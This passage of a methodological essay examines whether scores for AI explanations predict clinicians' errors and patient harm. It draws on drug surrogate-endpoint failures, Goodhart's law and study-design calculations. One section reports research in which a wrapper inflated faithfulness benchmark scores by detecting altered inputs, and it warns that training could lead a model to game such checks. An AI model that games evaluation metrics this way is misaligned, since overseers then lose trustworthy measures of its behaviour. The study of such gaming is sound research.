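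These figures describe different sets of events, so combining them would not give a reliable estimate of the time saved. The 52 minutes come from incidents that had become failures, while some of the 483 emergencies ended before becoming failures. An average could also hide the time lost when the tool is wrong. Suppose engineers need 10 minutes to confirm a correct answer, but lose 20 minutes on a wrong one before starting the usual 52-minute search. With 82% correct answers, the average would fall from 52 minutes to about 21, but nearly one incident in five would take 72 minutes. If the tool tends to fail on unfamiliar faults, these slower incidents could also be the most damaging.

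A good explanation could help here by letting engineers reject a wrong answer quickly. If the tool names a database as the cause and shows the measurements it used, an engineer might see within two minutes that the database had recovered before the outage began. To measure that benefit, researchers would need to record response times separately for incidents where the tool was wrong.

*DrP* (2025), which describes Meta's investigation platform, measures engineers' effort without counting the work of checking the platform's results. In a simulated comparison of three investigations, the platform reduced the on-call engineer's work by a factor of 4 for the simplest and 20 for the most complex, because it replaced a series of manual steps with the single step of reading the automated result. This measure overstates the saving for an engineer who also checks the result, and it counts the full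 saving even when an engineer accepts a wrong result.

*ARGUS* (2026) comes closer to having both an explanation score and a measure of speed. It tests an AI agent that collects evidence about faults in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and summarizes the likely cause. The researchers graded ten summaries against a rubric that included whether they named the specific fault, and interviewed six on-call engineers about how the agent affected their speed. But the engineers' overall impressions can't show whether they worked faster with better summaries. Testing that would require timing engineers on incidents whose summaries had different grades.

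### From a faster response to a patient

Hospital alerts work on a similar timescale, but reading time matters less. The deterioration tool in Rahman's interviews gives up to eight hours' warning, while written explanations added about seven seconds per X-ray in Kayser and colleagues' experiment. Those seconds could add up for a radiologist with a long list, but for a nurse with one alert, it matters much more whether she finds the explanation convincing enough to go and examine the patient.

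The outcomes that matter to the patient are death, complications and adverse events (harms caused by the care itself, such as a bad reaction to a drug). The clinical experiments in the earlier sections couldn't measure these because most used past cases and the intensive-care simulation used a mannequin. In the study closest to ordinary care, emergency physicians using an AI with heatmaps did not change their diagnoses, so the heatmaps had little opportunity to affect patients. These studies therefore provide no evidence of a link between explanation scores and patient harm, though a hospital trial could have found one.

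A trial that counts deaths may not show whether explanations affected them. Suppose a hospital randomly assigns some wards to use a sepsis alert that lists the three most important vital signs, and fewer patients die on those wards. The alert may have helped because it came early, triggered a treatment protocol, or led staff to check on patients more often. The list may have contributed a lot or nothing. An AI that reads electrocardiograms could likewise save lives by flagging high-risk patients to doctors, with no explanation. Readers of such a trial need to check whether clinicians saw an explanation, whether it differed between groups, and whether anyone scored its quality.

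Even if explanations change what clinicians do, the effect on patients would be much smaller. In an invented example, a system issues 1,000 sepsis alerts, of which 200 are correct. Without explanations, staff dismiss 40 of the correct alerts and act on 240 of the false ones. With persuasive explanations, they dismiss 30 correct alerts and act on 320 false ones. If prompt treatment saves one in 20 of the 10 additional patients treated for sepsis, the explanations prevent 0.5 deaths. They also lead staff to treat 80 more people who don't have sepsis, and if one in 100 of them has a serious reaction, that causes 0.8 serious reactions. A hospital that tracked only time to treatment would see an improvement, because more patients with sepsis would get antibiotics soon after the alert.

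## Why a proxy can improve while the outcome does not

In the sepsis example, time to treatment improved even though the explanations may have done patients more harm than good. Time to treatment was a surrogate endpoint, a measure researchers use in place of the outcome they care about because it is quicker or cheaper to observe. An explanation score is also a surrogate when a developer uses it in place of diagnostic error. Drug researchers have used surrogates for decades and have worked out in some detail how they can mislead.

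*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) describes one drug approval in which a surrogate measure correctly predicted a benefit to patients and another in which it did not. American regulators approved the diabetes drug Jardiance because it lowered blood glucose, and results two years later showed that it also reduced cardiovascular deaths. They approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it reduced plaque in the brain, but later results showed no effect on patients' outcomes, and the manufacturer withdrew it.

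### Drugs that corrected heartbeats and raised deaths

In the best-known failure of a proxy, drugs that improved the proxy killed people. *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies* (Molenberghs, Alonso and colleagues, 2014) reports that people with irregular heartbeats (arrhythmia) die of cardiac complications at almost four times the usual rate. The drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppressed arrhythmia effectively, and regulators approved them believing they would also prevent deaths.

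The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that belief. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) covers patients who had survived a heart attack and had at least six premature heartbeats an hour. All 2,309 patients first tried the drugs. The trial then randomly assigned only the 1,727 whose arrhythmia a drug had suppressed to a drug or a placebo, so the surrogate had already improved in everyone who went on to take a drug. The table gives the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months.

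| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia, or cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 22 patients treated, and the investigators stopped this part of the trial. The final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

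Patients with arrhythmia were more likely to die, but irregular beats may be partly a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them doesn't repair the damage. The drugs must also have had harmful effects that didn't show up in the count of irregular beats.

Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. If higher values are better for both the surrogate $S$ and the outcome $T$, and the superscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without the treatment, it occurs when

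$$E\big[S^{(1)}-S^{(0)}\big]>0,\qquad \operatorname{corr}(S,T)>0,\qquad E\big[T^{(1)}-T^{(0)}\big]<0$$

The treatment improves the surrogate, people with a better surrogate tend to have better outcomes, and the treatment still makes outcomes worse.

The same thing could happen with explanations. In this invented example, a hospital replaces heatmap method A with method B, which scores better.

| | Heatmaps with a high score | Errors when the score is high | Errors when the score is low | Errors overall |
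|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 30% | 10% | 20% | 17% |
| Method B | 70% | 16% | 26% | 19% |

With either method, doctors make fewer errors when the score is high. But switching to method B raises errors from 17% to 19%, because its heatmaps look more convincing and doctors accept more false flags at every score. If only the score affected errors, the switch would reduce them to 13%.

### Prentice's criteria

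Prentice's *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989) proposed a strict test for surrogates. A surrogate should capture any relationship between the treatment and the true outcome, so that a trial measuring only the surrogate still validly tests whether the treatment has an effect. Researchers usually break this down into four conditions. For explanations, the treatment $Z$ is the choice of what to show the user, the surrogate $S$ is the explanation's score, and the true outcome $T$ is whether the doctor makes an error or the patient comes to harm.

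| Condition | In symbols | For explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment affects the outcome | $P(T\mid Z)\neq P(T)$ | Doctors make more errors with some explanations than with others |
| The treatment affects the surrogate | $P(S\mid Z)\neq P(S)$ | Some explanations score higher than others |
| The surrogate predicts the outcome | $P(T\mid S)\neq P(T)$ | The error rate differs between high and low scores |
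| The surrogate captures the whole effect | $P(T\mid S,Z)=P(T\mid S)$ | Among explanations with the same score, the error rate is the same whichever one the doctor saw |

With methods A and B, the score fails the condition that a proxy must capture the whole effect on the outcome. When the score is high, doctors make errors in 10% of cases with one method and 16% with the other, so the score does not measure something about the heatmaps that affects errors.

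Experiments give reasons to doubt two of these conditions. When Amarasinghe and colleagues replaced real explanations with random ones, the revenue lost by fraud analysts did not detectably change, so the treatment may not have affected the outcome. In Xu and colleagues' skin experiment, when the AI was right, written text helped laypeople more than heatmaps did, even when dermatologists had rated both as poor. Two explanations rated poor can still differ in quality, but the result suggests that format can matter when quality is roughly equal, and an automatic score would have to account for that too.

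It is also hard to show that a surrogate captures a treatment's whole effect on the outcome. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of a multiple sclerosis drug, follows the common practice of accepting that it does if the treatment's effect on the outcome is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the surrogate. A small experiment can pass that test just because it has too few participants to detect the remaining effect. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a reporting guideline, calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

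### Why agreement across trials is stronger evidence

Many researchers now check both whether patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes (the patient level) and whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more (the trial level). *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) shows that a surrogate can do very well at the patient level and fail at the trial level.

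The main example is pathological complete response in breast cancer, which means that drug treatment before surgery has left no detectable invasive tumour. Patients who reached it later had relapses and other serious events at less than half the rate of those who didn't (hazard ratio 0.44). But across 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients, the treatments' effects on complete response accounted for only 3% of the variation in their effects on event-free survival. So a drug that made more tumours disappear did not reliably prevent more of these later events.

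A proxy and an outcome can be correlated because a prognostic factor affects both. A patient with a less aggressive cancer is more likely both to respond completely to treatment and to stay well, so response and survival are correlated even if producing the response does nothing for survival. A treatment may also affect the outcome in ways that don't involve the proxy, as the heart drugs did.

A surrogate can correlate strongly with the outcome both among patients and across trials. In early HER2-positive breast cancer, the correlation between disease-free survival and overall survival was 0.90 among patients. Across trials, the treatments' effects on disease-free survival accounted for 85% of the variation in their effects on overall survival, in an analysis that left out one trial with unusual results.

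Nguyen and colleagues' experiment measured correlations between heatmap placement and accuracy across photographs, which is equivalent to patient-level evidence in medicine. Easy photographs can inflate these correlations, just as less aggressive cancers can inflate patient-level ones. Trial-level evidence would come from many comparisons of one explanation with another, in which larger differences in score went with larger differences in error. Colin and colleagues came closer because each of their data points was an explanation method, but they had only six.

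Even good trial-level evidence can go out of date. In advanced colorectal cancer, effects on progression-free survival accounted for 98% of the variation in effects on overall survival when patients had few other drug options. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the figure was 46%. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the growing number of later treatments can weaken the relationship. A more accurate AI, a new screen layout or more experienced users might similarly weaken the relationship between explanation quality metrics and clinical outcomes.

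Hsiao and colleagues try to measure this risk when a new study records only the surrogate. They start with the relationship between surrogate and outcome in an earlier study, generate many alternatives that differ from it by a controlled amount, and calculate how often the new treatment would be harmful. If small changes reverse the benefit, the surrogate is risky to use. The method can't determine how much the relationship has actually changed. Judging that requires knowledge of the disease or, for explanations, of the users and their work.

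### Correlations along a chain

A developer might hope to validate a score one link at a time, by showing that it correlates with better decisions and relying on earlier evidence that better decisions correlate with better outcomes. But two positive correlations don't guarantee a third. If $r_{12}$ is the correlation between score and decision, and $r_{23}$ is the correlation between decision and outcome, then the correlation between score and outcome, $r_{13}$, can lie anywhere in the range

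$$r_{12}\,r_{23}\;\pm\;\sqrt{(1-r_{12}^2)(1-r_{23}^2)}$$

With both links at 0.5, this is $0.25\pm0.75$, or anywhere from −0.5 to 1.

| Correlation at each of two links | Lowest possible overall | Simple chain | Highest possible overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.82 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1 |

Tumour size could produce a negative correlation between heatmap scores and survival. Large, advanced tumours are easy for a heatmap to cover and easy for a doctor to diagnose, so high scores go with correct decisions. Correct decisions can also go with longer survival, because patients get the right treatment, but patients with large tumours still tend to die sooner.

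The simple chain in the table assumes linear relations and no side paths such as tumour size, so the score is related to the outcome only through the decision. The correlations then multiply. Two links of 0.5 give a correlation of 0.25, and four give $0.5^4\approx0.06$, which accounts for about 0.4% of the variation in outcomes. The chain at the start, from heatmap score to patient, has five links.

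The measured correlations are even weaker. The highest correlation Nguyen and colleagues found between heatmap placement and user accuracy was 0.22. If accuracy correlated with patient outcomes at 0.5, and placement was related to outcomes only through accuracy, placement would correlate with outcomes at 0.11. A score could still matter for some patients, but a developer couldn't infer much about patient safety from it.

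### When the score becomes the target

These problems can arise even if nobody tries to raise the score, and optimizing for the score adds another problem. The economist Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once people used them for control. Strathern later generalized this to say that a measure stops being a good measure once people start aiming at it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies Goodhart's law to AI benchmarks, where optimizing for a test weakens the link between the test score and the ability the test was meant to detect.

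Simply choosing the explanation method with the highest score can exaggerate progress. Suppose a developer tries 100 methods whose scores and usefulness follow bell curves and correlate at 0.2. The top scorer will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average on the score but only about 0.5 above average on usefulness, which is still an improvement. The greater danger is that the developer changes the system in a way that raises the score but means it no longer tracks usefulness.

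In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) deliberately raised scores on two metrics, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, without improving the explanations. Comprehensiveness tests an explanation by deleting the words it selected, and sufficiency tests it by keeping only those words. In one task, a model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the explanation was the 10% of words with the highest attributions. Altered reviews look different from ordinary ones, so Hsia and colleagues trained a second model to recognise the altered reviews and wrapped the classifier in a program with three rules.

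1. If the review is unaltered, return the classifier's usual answer.
2. If only the selected words are present, return the predicted label with full confidence.
3. If the selected words are missing, return no confidence in that label.

For ordinary reviews, the predictions and explanations generally stayed the same, and classification performance did not change. The scores rose enormously.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness before | Comprehensiveness after |
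|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the wrapper, even randomly selected words scored higher than any of the real methods did without it. Sufficiency improved less on the film reviews because the classifier was already 86% confident on average when given only the selected words.

The metric is correct in a sense, since the wrapped system does lose confidence when the selected words are removed, but nobody uses the system on reviews with those words missing. Inspecting the code might expose this kind of cheating, but training that rewards a high score could push a model towards similar behaviour without anyone intending it. A chest X-ray network that learned to lose confidence whenever part of an image was blacked out could get an excellent deletion score. Doctors never see images altered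 in this way, so they would make the same errors as before.

Hsia and colleagues also defeated EVAL-X, a metric designed to detect explanations that encode the answer without giving the reader evidence, such as a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". EVAL-X checks whether a separately trained model can predict the correct label from the explanation alone. Hsia and colleagues took the classifier's answer and selected words from the review that were typical of that label in the training data, without examining how the classifier reached that answer. Given ten such words, the separate model predicted the correct label 83.7% of the time, close enough to the classifier's 92.5% to pass.

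They object that researchers can raise these explanation scores without producing anything a reasonable person would call a better explanation. They don't conclude that benchmarks are useless, because optimizing a good one can produce something valuable. Reducing errors on ImageNet, for example, required real advances in computer vision.

### Training on one faithfulness metric and testing on others

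A less extreme test is to train a model on one metric, without trying to game it, and see whether the others improve. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with language models' chains of thought. The researchers generated several chains for each question and used one metric to pick the most and least faithful. They then trained the model either to imitate the most faithful chain or to favor it over the least faithful one. They tested three models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, using six metrics.

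Four of the metrics alter the chain and check how the model's confidence in its answer changes. Early Answering cuts the chain short, Adding Mistake inserts an error, and Filler Token replaces the text with meaningless symbols. If the chain is faithful, each of these changes should lower the model's confidence in its original answer. Paraphrasing rewords part of the chain, which should not change the answer.

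Training on one of these four metrics improved another in 96 of 144 combinations of metrics, model, training method and dataset, only moderately more than the half expected by chance. Training on Adding Mistake made Paraphrasing worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model trained to react to changes in the text may also react to harmless rewording.

Merging a model trained on Early Answering with one trained on Filler Token showed the conflict more clearly. On one set of questions, the Early Answering score rose from 0.12 to 0.38 and the Filler Token score from 0.15 to 0.38. The Paraphrasing score moved further from its ideal value of zero, from −0.02 to −0.04. A developer who reported only the first two scores would appear to have made the reasoning far more faithful.

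Another metric removes the knowledge behind a reasoning step from the model and checks whether the answer changes. Gains from training on this metric carried over more reliably to the metrics that rely on the input or written chain, which improved in 47 of 55 combinations (excluding one model and training method on the second dataset). This metric may therefore be a better training target, although metrics can agree without any of them being correct.

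These results are much less alarming than those of the film review experiment. The models' accuracy also rose by 6 to 8 percentage points on average on one dataset and stayed about the same on the other, so training didn't simply teach them to game the tests. But Sun and colleagues ran no user study. They argue that people can't judge whether written reasoning reflects what happens inside a model. That is a good reason not to ask people to rate faithfulness, but researchers could still test whether people make fewer mistakes with the reasoning that scores higher.

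### Proxy gains in interpretability research

Researchers who study the inner workings of language models have a similar problem with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into a large set of features, with only a few active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a concept that a person can recognise. Nobody has a list of the model's true features, so developers usually judge an autoencoder by how accurately it reconstructs the activity with a given number of active features.

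In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders with better reconstruction also do better on other tasks. They trained over 200 autoencoders of seven designs and evaluated them with eight metrics, some based on practical tasks. One tests whether changing certain features removes a language model's knowledge of biology while leaving its other knowledge intact. Another, spurious correlation removal, tests whether switching features off stops a classifier from using gender to guess someone's profession.

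Better reconstruction did not reliably predict better results on other metrics. Choosing by reconstruction alone would have ruled out Matryoshka, a design that was slightly worse than some others at reconstruction but did best on five of the eight metrics at commonly used numbers of active features.

However, some of the replacement tests were poor proxies themselves. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who had helped to develop SAEBench, audited several of the metrics using artificial data with known features. Spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect set of features below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders. At its standard setting, targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether related concepts have separate features, had a correlation of −0.03 with one measure of true quality. On a real language model, both metrics could give worse scores as training continued.

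Matryoshka had come first on both of these metrics, so the evidence for its practical advantage is weaker than it seemed. It also led on three others. One of them, which tests whether a few features are enough to identify a concept, tracked true quality reasonably well in the audit. This still supports Karvonen and colleagues' warning about reconstruction, but a metric that resembles a practical task needs validation as much as the metric it replaces.

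### Where the comparison with drugs fails

An explanation can affect an outcome only through a user, who can ignore it, whereas the drug in CAST acted on the heart whether or not the patient understood it. The fraud analysts may have stopped reading explanations by the time they saw the random ones, and the intensive-care doctors did not look at explanations significantly more often when the advice was unsafe. If an experiment finds no relation between score and error, the quality of the explanation may not matter for the task, or users may not have paid attention to it. Ignoring explanations also limits the harm that a bad one can do.

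Doctors measure most medical surrogates, such as heart rhythm, after a drug has acted on the patient. A computer can score an explanation, such as a heatmap, before any doctor sees it, so the score is more like a measurement of the drug's purity. The share of wrong AI advice that doctors accept is closer to a medical surrogate, because it reflects how doctors respond to the explanation.

Users may also compensate for a bad explanation. Medicine has a partial parallel, which Buyse and colleagues consider arguably the most important reason a surrogate can fail at the trial level. When breast cancer patients don't have a complete response to a drug, their doctors may give them more aggressive treatment after surgery. If that treatment works, patients given a drug with a lower response rate can have the same survival as those given a drug with a higher one. Similarly, a doctor who sees a heatmap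 in an odd place may examine the X-ray more carefully and catch an error they would have missed with a well-placed heatmap. An experiment could then find as many errors with high-scoring heatmaps as with low-scoring ones, even though the heatmaps influenced every decision.

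## What a predictive-validity study would have to show

People make at least three claims for explanation scores. A hospital might treat a low-scoring heatmap as a warning that the doctor is likely to misread that X-ray. It might choose between two explanation methods by their average scores. A developer might change the system to raise the score and expect fewer errors. One claim can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own comparison.

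| Claim | What researchers compare | One data point |
|---|---|---|
| A low score warns of an error on this case | Different cases, explained by one method | A case |
| Methods with higher average scores lead to fewer errors | Different methods, on the same cases | A method |
| Raising the score reduces errors | Higher- and lower-scoring explanations of the same case, assigned at random | A decision |

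A low explanation score can work as a warning even if the heatmap has no effect on the doctor. High scores may simply go with easy cases, such as large tumours, so low scores may identify difficult X-rays that the hospital could send to a second reader. This would not be a reason to expect a better heatmap to reduce errors. The score also has to improve on simpler warnings. Chen and colleagues advise teams to show that simpler tools fail before turning to explanations, and cite research in which the model's confidence was a competitive alternative. A study of warnings should therefore test whether the score still predicts errors among cases where the model is equally confident.

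It is harder for a developer to prove that raising the score reduces errors, because the effect can depend on how the score was raised. Hsia and colleagues' wrapper greatly raised scores while barely changing the explanations users saw. A study should therefore test at least two ways of raising the score. If both raise it equally but only one reduces errors, the score fails Prentice's condition that a surrogate must capture the whole effect on the outcome.

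### Changing the explanation and nothing else

A team testing whether better-placed heatmaps reduce errors on chest X-rays should fix the formula for the score and write down the effect it expects before any doctor takes part. It might predict that raising the hit rate from 0.5 to 0.7 will lower acceptance of wrong flags by 6 percentage points. If the team chose the score afterwards from 20 unrelated metrics, there would be a 64% probability that at least one reached significance at the 5% level by chance alone, and the literature contains over 400 metrics.

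Every group of doctors should then see the same X-rays with the same flags, so that the AI's accuracy doesn't vary with the format, as GPT-4's did in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment.

The display should stay the same too. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with structured attention graphs, which show how combinations of image regions affect a classifier. People took 140% longer with these than with ordinary heatmaps. Adding interactive arrows cut response times by 30% and raised accuracy by 30%. A score based only on an explanation's content would not reflect an improvement like that.

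Ideally, the study would have four groups, shown higher-scoring heatmaps, lower-scoring heatmaps, random heatmaps or none. The random heatmaps would serve the same purpose as Colin and colleagues' non-informative control. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that LIME selected raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points compared with no explanation, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. Without the random group, the whole 10-point gain would have seemed to come from LIME's choice of words.

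Satisfaction has the same problem. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested an assistant that taught people chess and concluded that most explanations increase satisfaction regardless of their quality or correctness.

The team can randomise doctors or individual X-rays. If it randomises X-rays, each doctor sees both good and bad heatmaps, so differences in skill between doctors matter less and the study can be smaller. But a doctor who notices several bad heatmaps may stop looking at all of them, as the fraud analysts may have done. Randomising doctors, so that each sees only one kind, avoids this but requires more doctors. On hospital wards, where staff share screens and discuss patients, randomising whole wards makes more sense.

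The cases must include enough wrong advice. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) points out that people who trust a nearly perfect AI are almost always right, so every kind of explanation looks good. The study set the AI's accuracy and sought participants who could follow an explanation but couldn't check the answer. That design is sensible for studying persuasion, but a hospital also needs to know how often its own doctors, who can check the answer, will catch an error.

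Adding wrong advice may make doctors more sceptical than they would be at work, because they see more errors. The team can partly correct for this by reporting results for right and wrong advice separately, then weighting them by the AI's real accuracy. Testing a smaller group with errors at the AI's real rate would show whether the added scepticism had changed the results.

A predictive-validity study should measure errors, response time and harm separately, and split errors into wrong advice accepted and right advice rejected. Users' confidence can't replace any of these measures. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations raised 28 people's confidence in predicting GPT-4's behaviour from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

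After estimating the relation between score and error, the team should use it to predict results for a hospital, an explanation method and an AI model that weren't used in the estimate. The correlations that Liedeker and colleagues found didn't carry over from one dataset to another. Their predictions also often got worse as they added metrics, which is a reason to prefer one score chosen in advance to a fitted combination. If the team predicts a 6-point reduction at a new hospital and finds a 1-point reduction, with a confidence interval from −2 to 4, the prediction has failed there, even if the correlation was strong at the first hospital.

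### How many cases, methods and patients

The required sample depends on which claim the team is testing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation $r$ at the 5% significance level, a study needs about

$$n=\left(\frac{2.80}{\operatorname{artanh} r}\right)^2+3$$

independent data points. For $r=0.3$, that is 85.

For a warning about individual cases, 85 X-rays is manageable, but the formula assumes that the study measures each X-ray's error rate precisely. If only two doctors read each X-ray and the measured error rates have a reliability of one third, a true correlation of 0.3 shrinks to 0.17, and the study needs about 260 X-rays. Having 16 doctors read each X-ray would raise the reliability to 0.8 and reduce the number of X-rays needed to about 107. But that takes over 1,700 readings instead of about 520, so adding X-rays is usually more efficient than adding doctors.

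For a comparison of methods, 85 is a very large number.

| Methods compared | Smallest correlation with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.92 |
| 12 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.59 |
| 40 | 0.43 |
| 85 | 0.30 |

Colin and colleagues compared six methods, and few benchmarks include many more. Running LIME with 85 different settings wouldn't make up for the small number of methods, because the variants would share most of LIME's strengths and faults. Laboratories could instead pool their experiments into trial-level evidence, counting each comparison of two methods as one data point.

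To test whether raising the score reduces errors, the team compares two proportions, $p_1$ and $p_2$. Each group needs about

$$n=7.85\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Suppose better heatmaps reduce the share of wrong flags that doctors accept from 50% to 40%. To detect this, a study needs 385 decisions about wrong flags in each group. That takes about 1,900 decisions per group if one flag in five is wrong, but only 770 if the researchers make half the flags wrong.

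One doctor's decisions tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of decisions by different doctors. The sample has to grow by a factor called the design effect:

$$\text{Design effect}=1+(m-1)\times\text{ICC}$$

Here $m$ is the number of decisions per doctor, and ICC is the intracluster correlation, which measures how alike one doctor's decisions are. If each doctor judges 20 wrong flags and the ICC is 0.05, the design effect is 1.95. Each group then needs about 750 decisions on wrong flags, which takes 38 doctors. That is a large experiment, but Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 clinicians for theirs.

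Harm to patients is much harder to study. Detecting a fall in adverse events from 5% to 4.5% takes about 28,400 patients per arm. If hospitals randomise wards with 100 patients each and the ICC is 0.01, it takes about 56,500 patients, or 565 wards, per arm. This 10% relative reduction would also be remarkable for a change in heatmaps when both arms receive the same AI advice.

A trial of that size would still compare only two explanations. Researchers would need about 85 such comparisons and 9.6 million patients to show a correlation of 0.3 between the score and harm across methods. Nobody will run a study that large, so a realistic programme would test the score against clinicians' errors and then check for harm in one or two large trials.

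### A cheaper sequence

Most scores don't justify a large trial, and a team can often find this out for much less money. It can start by calculating how much any explanation could help, continue with simulated users and with clinicians who judge written cases, and run a field trial only if the earlier results are good.

#### Calculate the room for improvement

Guo and colleagues provide a way to do the first calculation. Let $R_\varnothing$ be the average payoff of the best decision-maker who knows only how common a disease is, and $R_X$ the average payoff of the best decision-maker who also uses all the information about each patient. The most that anyone could gain from that information is

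$$\Delta = R_X-R_\varnothing$$

In their example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease is worth 1, an unnecessary biopsy 0, and no biopsy 0.5. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, they estimate $\Delta$ at about 0.12, roughly 25% of the payoff without the information. They take this as a sign that explanations could help.

They also prove that an ideal decision-maker gains nothing from the explanation. A program computes the heatmap from the X-ray and the model's output, so the heatmap can't contain information about the disease that isn't already in those two. Explanations can help only because people don't extract everything from the X-ray on their own.

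The team therefore needs to know how well doctors already do without heatmaps. Suppose they judge 86% of flags correctly, and the best possible reader could judge 90% correctly. Then no heatmap can add more than 4 percentage points. If better heatmaps added 1 point, detecting the rise to 87% would take about 18,300 decisions per group, even before adjusting for the design effect. A team that could collect only 500 per group should not run the study.

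Guo and colleagues applied a similar test to two published experiments. In one, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost no useful information that people had missed, and none of the four kinds changed accuracy by more than 2 percentage points. In the other, on hotel reviews, people without explanations had captured only about a fifth of the available value, and explanations improved accuracy. Both results fit the theory, but Guo and colleagues already knew the outcomes, so predicting the result of a new experiment would be better evidence.

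The bound is also less firm for images than the mathematics implies. To avoid overfitting, Guo and colleagues group similar cases, which discards detail that a radiologist might use. A good radiologist could therefore exceed the estimated limit. In the biopsy example, they used a simple rule to derive the doctors' decisions from radiology reports. The value left after accounting for these decisions was still about 0.12. Taken literally, this means the decisions added almost no information beyond how common the disease was, which is hard to believe of real doctors.

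This calculation can rule out a hopeless study, but it can't validate a score, because the limit is the same for every explanation of the same cases.

#### Simulate the users

One kind of simulated user is a machine learning model trained on the information participants would see. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, call such tests SimEvals. For each explanation method, they train a model to answer the question people will face, such as whether the AI being explained learned from faulty data, and measure its accuracy on new examples. If the trained model can't answer from the explanation, people probably can't either.

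When one explanation had a significant advantage over another in SimEvals, people did significantly better with it too, but smaller differences may not carry over to people. The simulated users have no cognitive biases, so SimEvals can show that an explanation lacks useful information but not that it persuades people to accept wrong advice.

Language models might imitate people more closely. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) adapted five human studies and ran them with 14 models that accept text and images. The average rank correlation between the models' and people's rankings of the explanations was 0.65. In one study, which tested whether explanations helped people use AI advice to predict income, all 14 models had a positive correlation with the human ranking, but the confidence intervals for six of them extended below zero.

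The average is weaker evidence than it looks, because three of the five studies compared only three conditions, and a random ranking of three conditions would give a correlation of at least 0.5 half the time. The confidence intervals also don't account for uncertainty in the human rankings. In one study, the three groups' accuracy was so close (63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0%) that repeating the experiment might change their ranking.

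Kenny and colleagues explain when a simulation should get the order right. If $\mu_i$ is people's average result with explanation $i$ and $\epsilon_i$ is the simulation's error, the order is safe whenever

$$|\epsilon_i-\epsilon_j|<|\mu_i-\mu_j|$$

Suppose doctors are 80% accurate with one heatmap and 78% accurate with another. If a simulation overestimates the first by 3 points and the second by 6, it gives 83% and 84%, which reverses their order. Simulations are therefore least reliable for ranking explanations that are similarly useful, as established methods often are.

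Other evidence on whether language models can stand in for people is also mixed. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews attempts to validate them for this use and reports a wide range of correlations on survey questions. In the experiment on predicting GPT-4's behaviour, a language model's yes-or-no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. Kenny and colleagues recommend simulation to complement user testing. Simulation seems reasonable for choosing which explanations to test on people, but not for estimating how often doctors will accept wrong advice.

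#### Test clinicians, then wards

The next stage uses vignettes, which are short clinical cases with known answers. They are the best way to test whether raising the score reduces errors, because researchers can show different explanations of the same X-ray and choose how often the AI is wrong. The team would need 152 doctors, with 38 in each of the four groups. If doctors accept wrong flags equally often with higher-scoring and lower-scoring heatmaps, and the confidence interval excludes any useful difference, there is no reason to continue.

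Vignettes leave out interruptions, long queues and the chance to examine the patient, so a good result would still have to be repeated in ordinary clinical work. In the field trial, some wards would get the higher-scoring explanations and others the lower-scoring ones, with the same AI advice. Experts who don't know which explanation the doctor saw would check a sample of decisions for errors. The hospital's records would supply response times and adverse events.

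The trial also needs a third arm without explanations to test whether showing one helps at all. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which adding explanations to AI advice did not significantly improve decisions, so even the better explanation may not be worth showing.

### What existing checklists require

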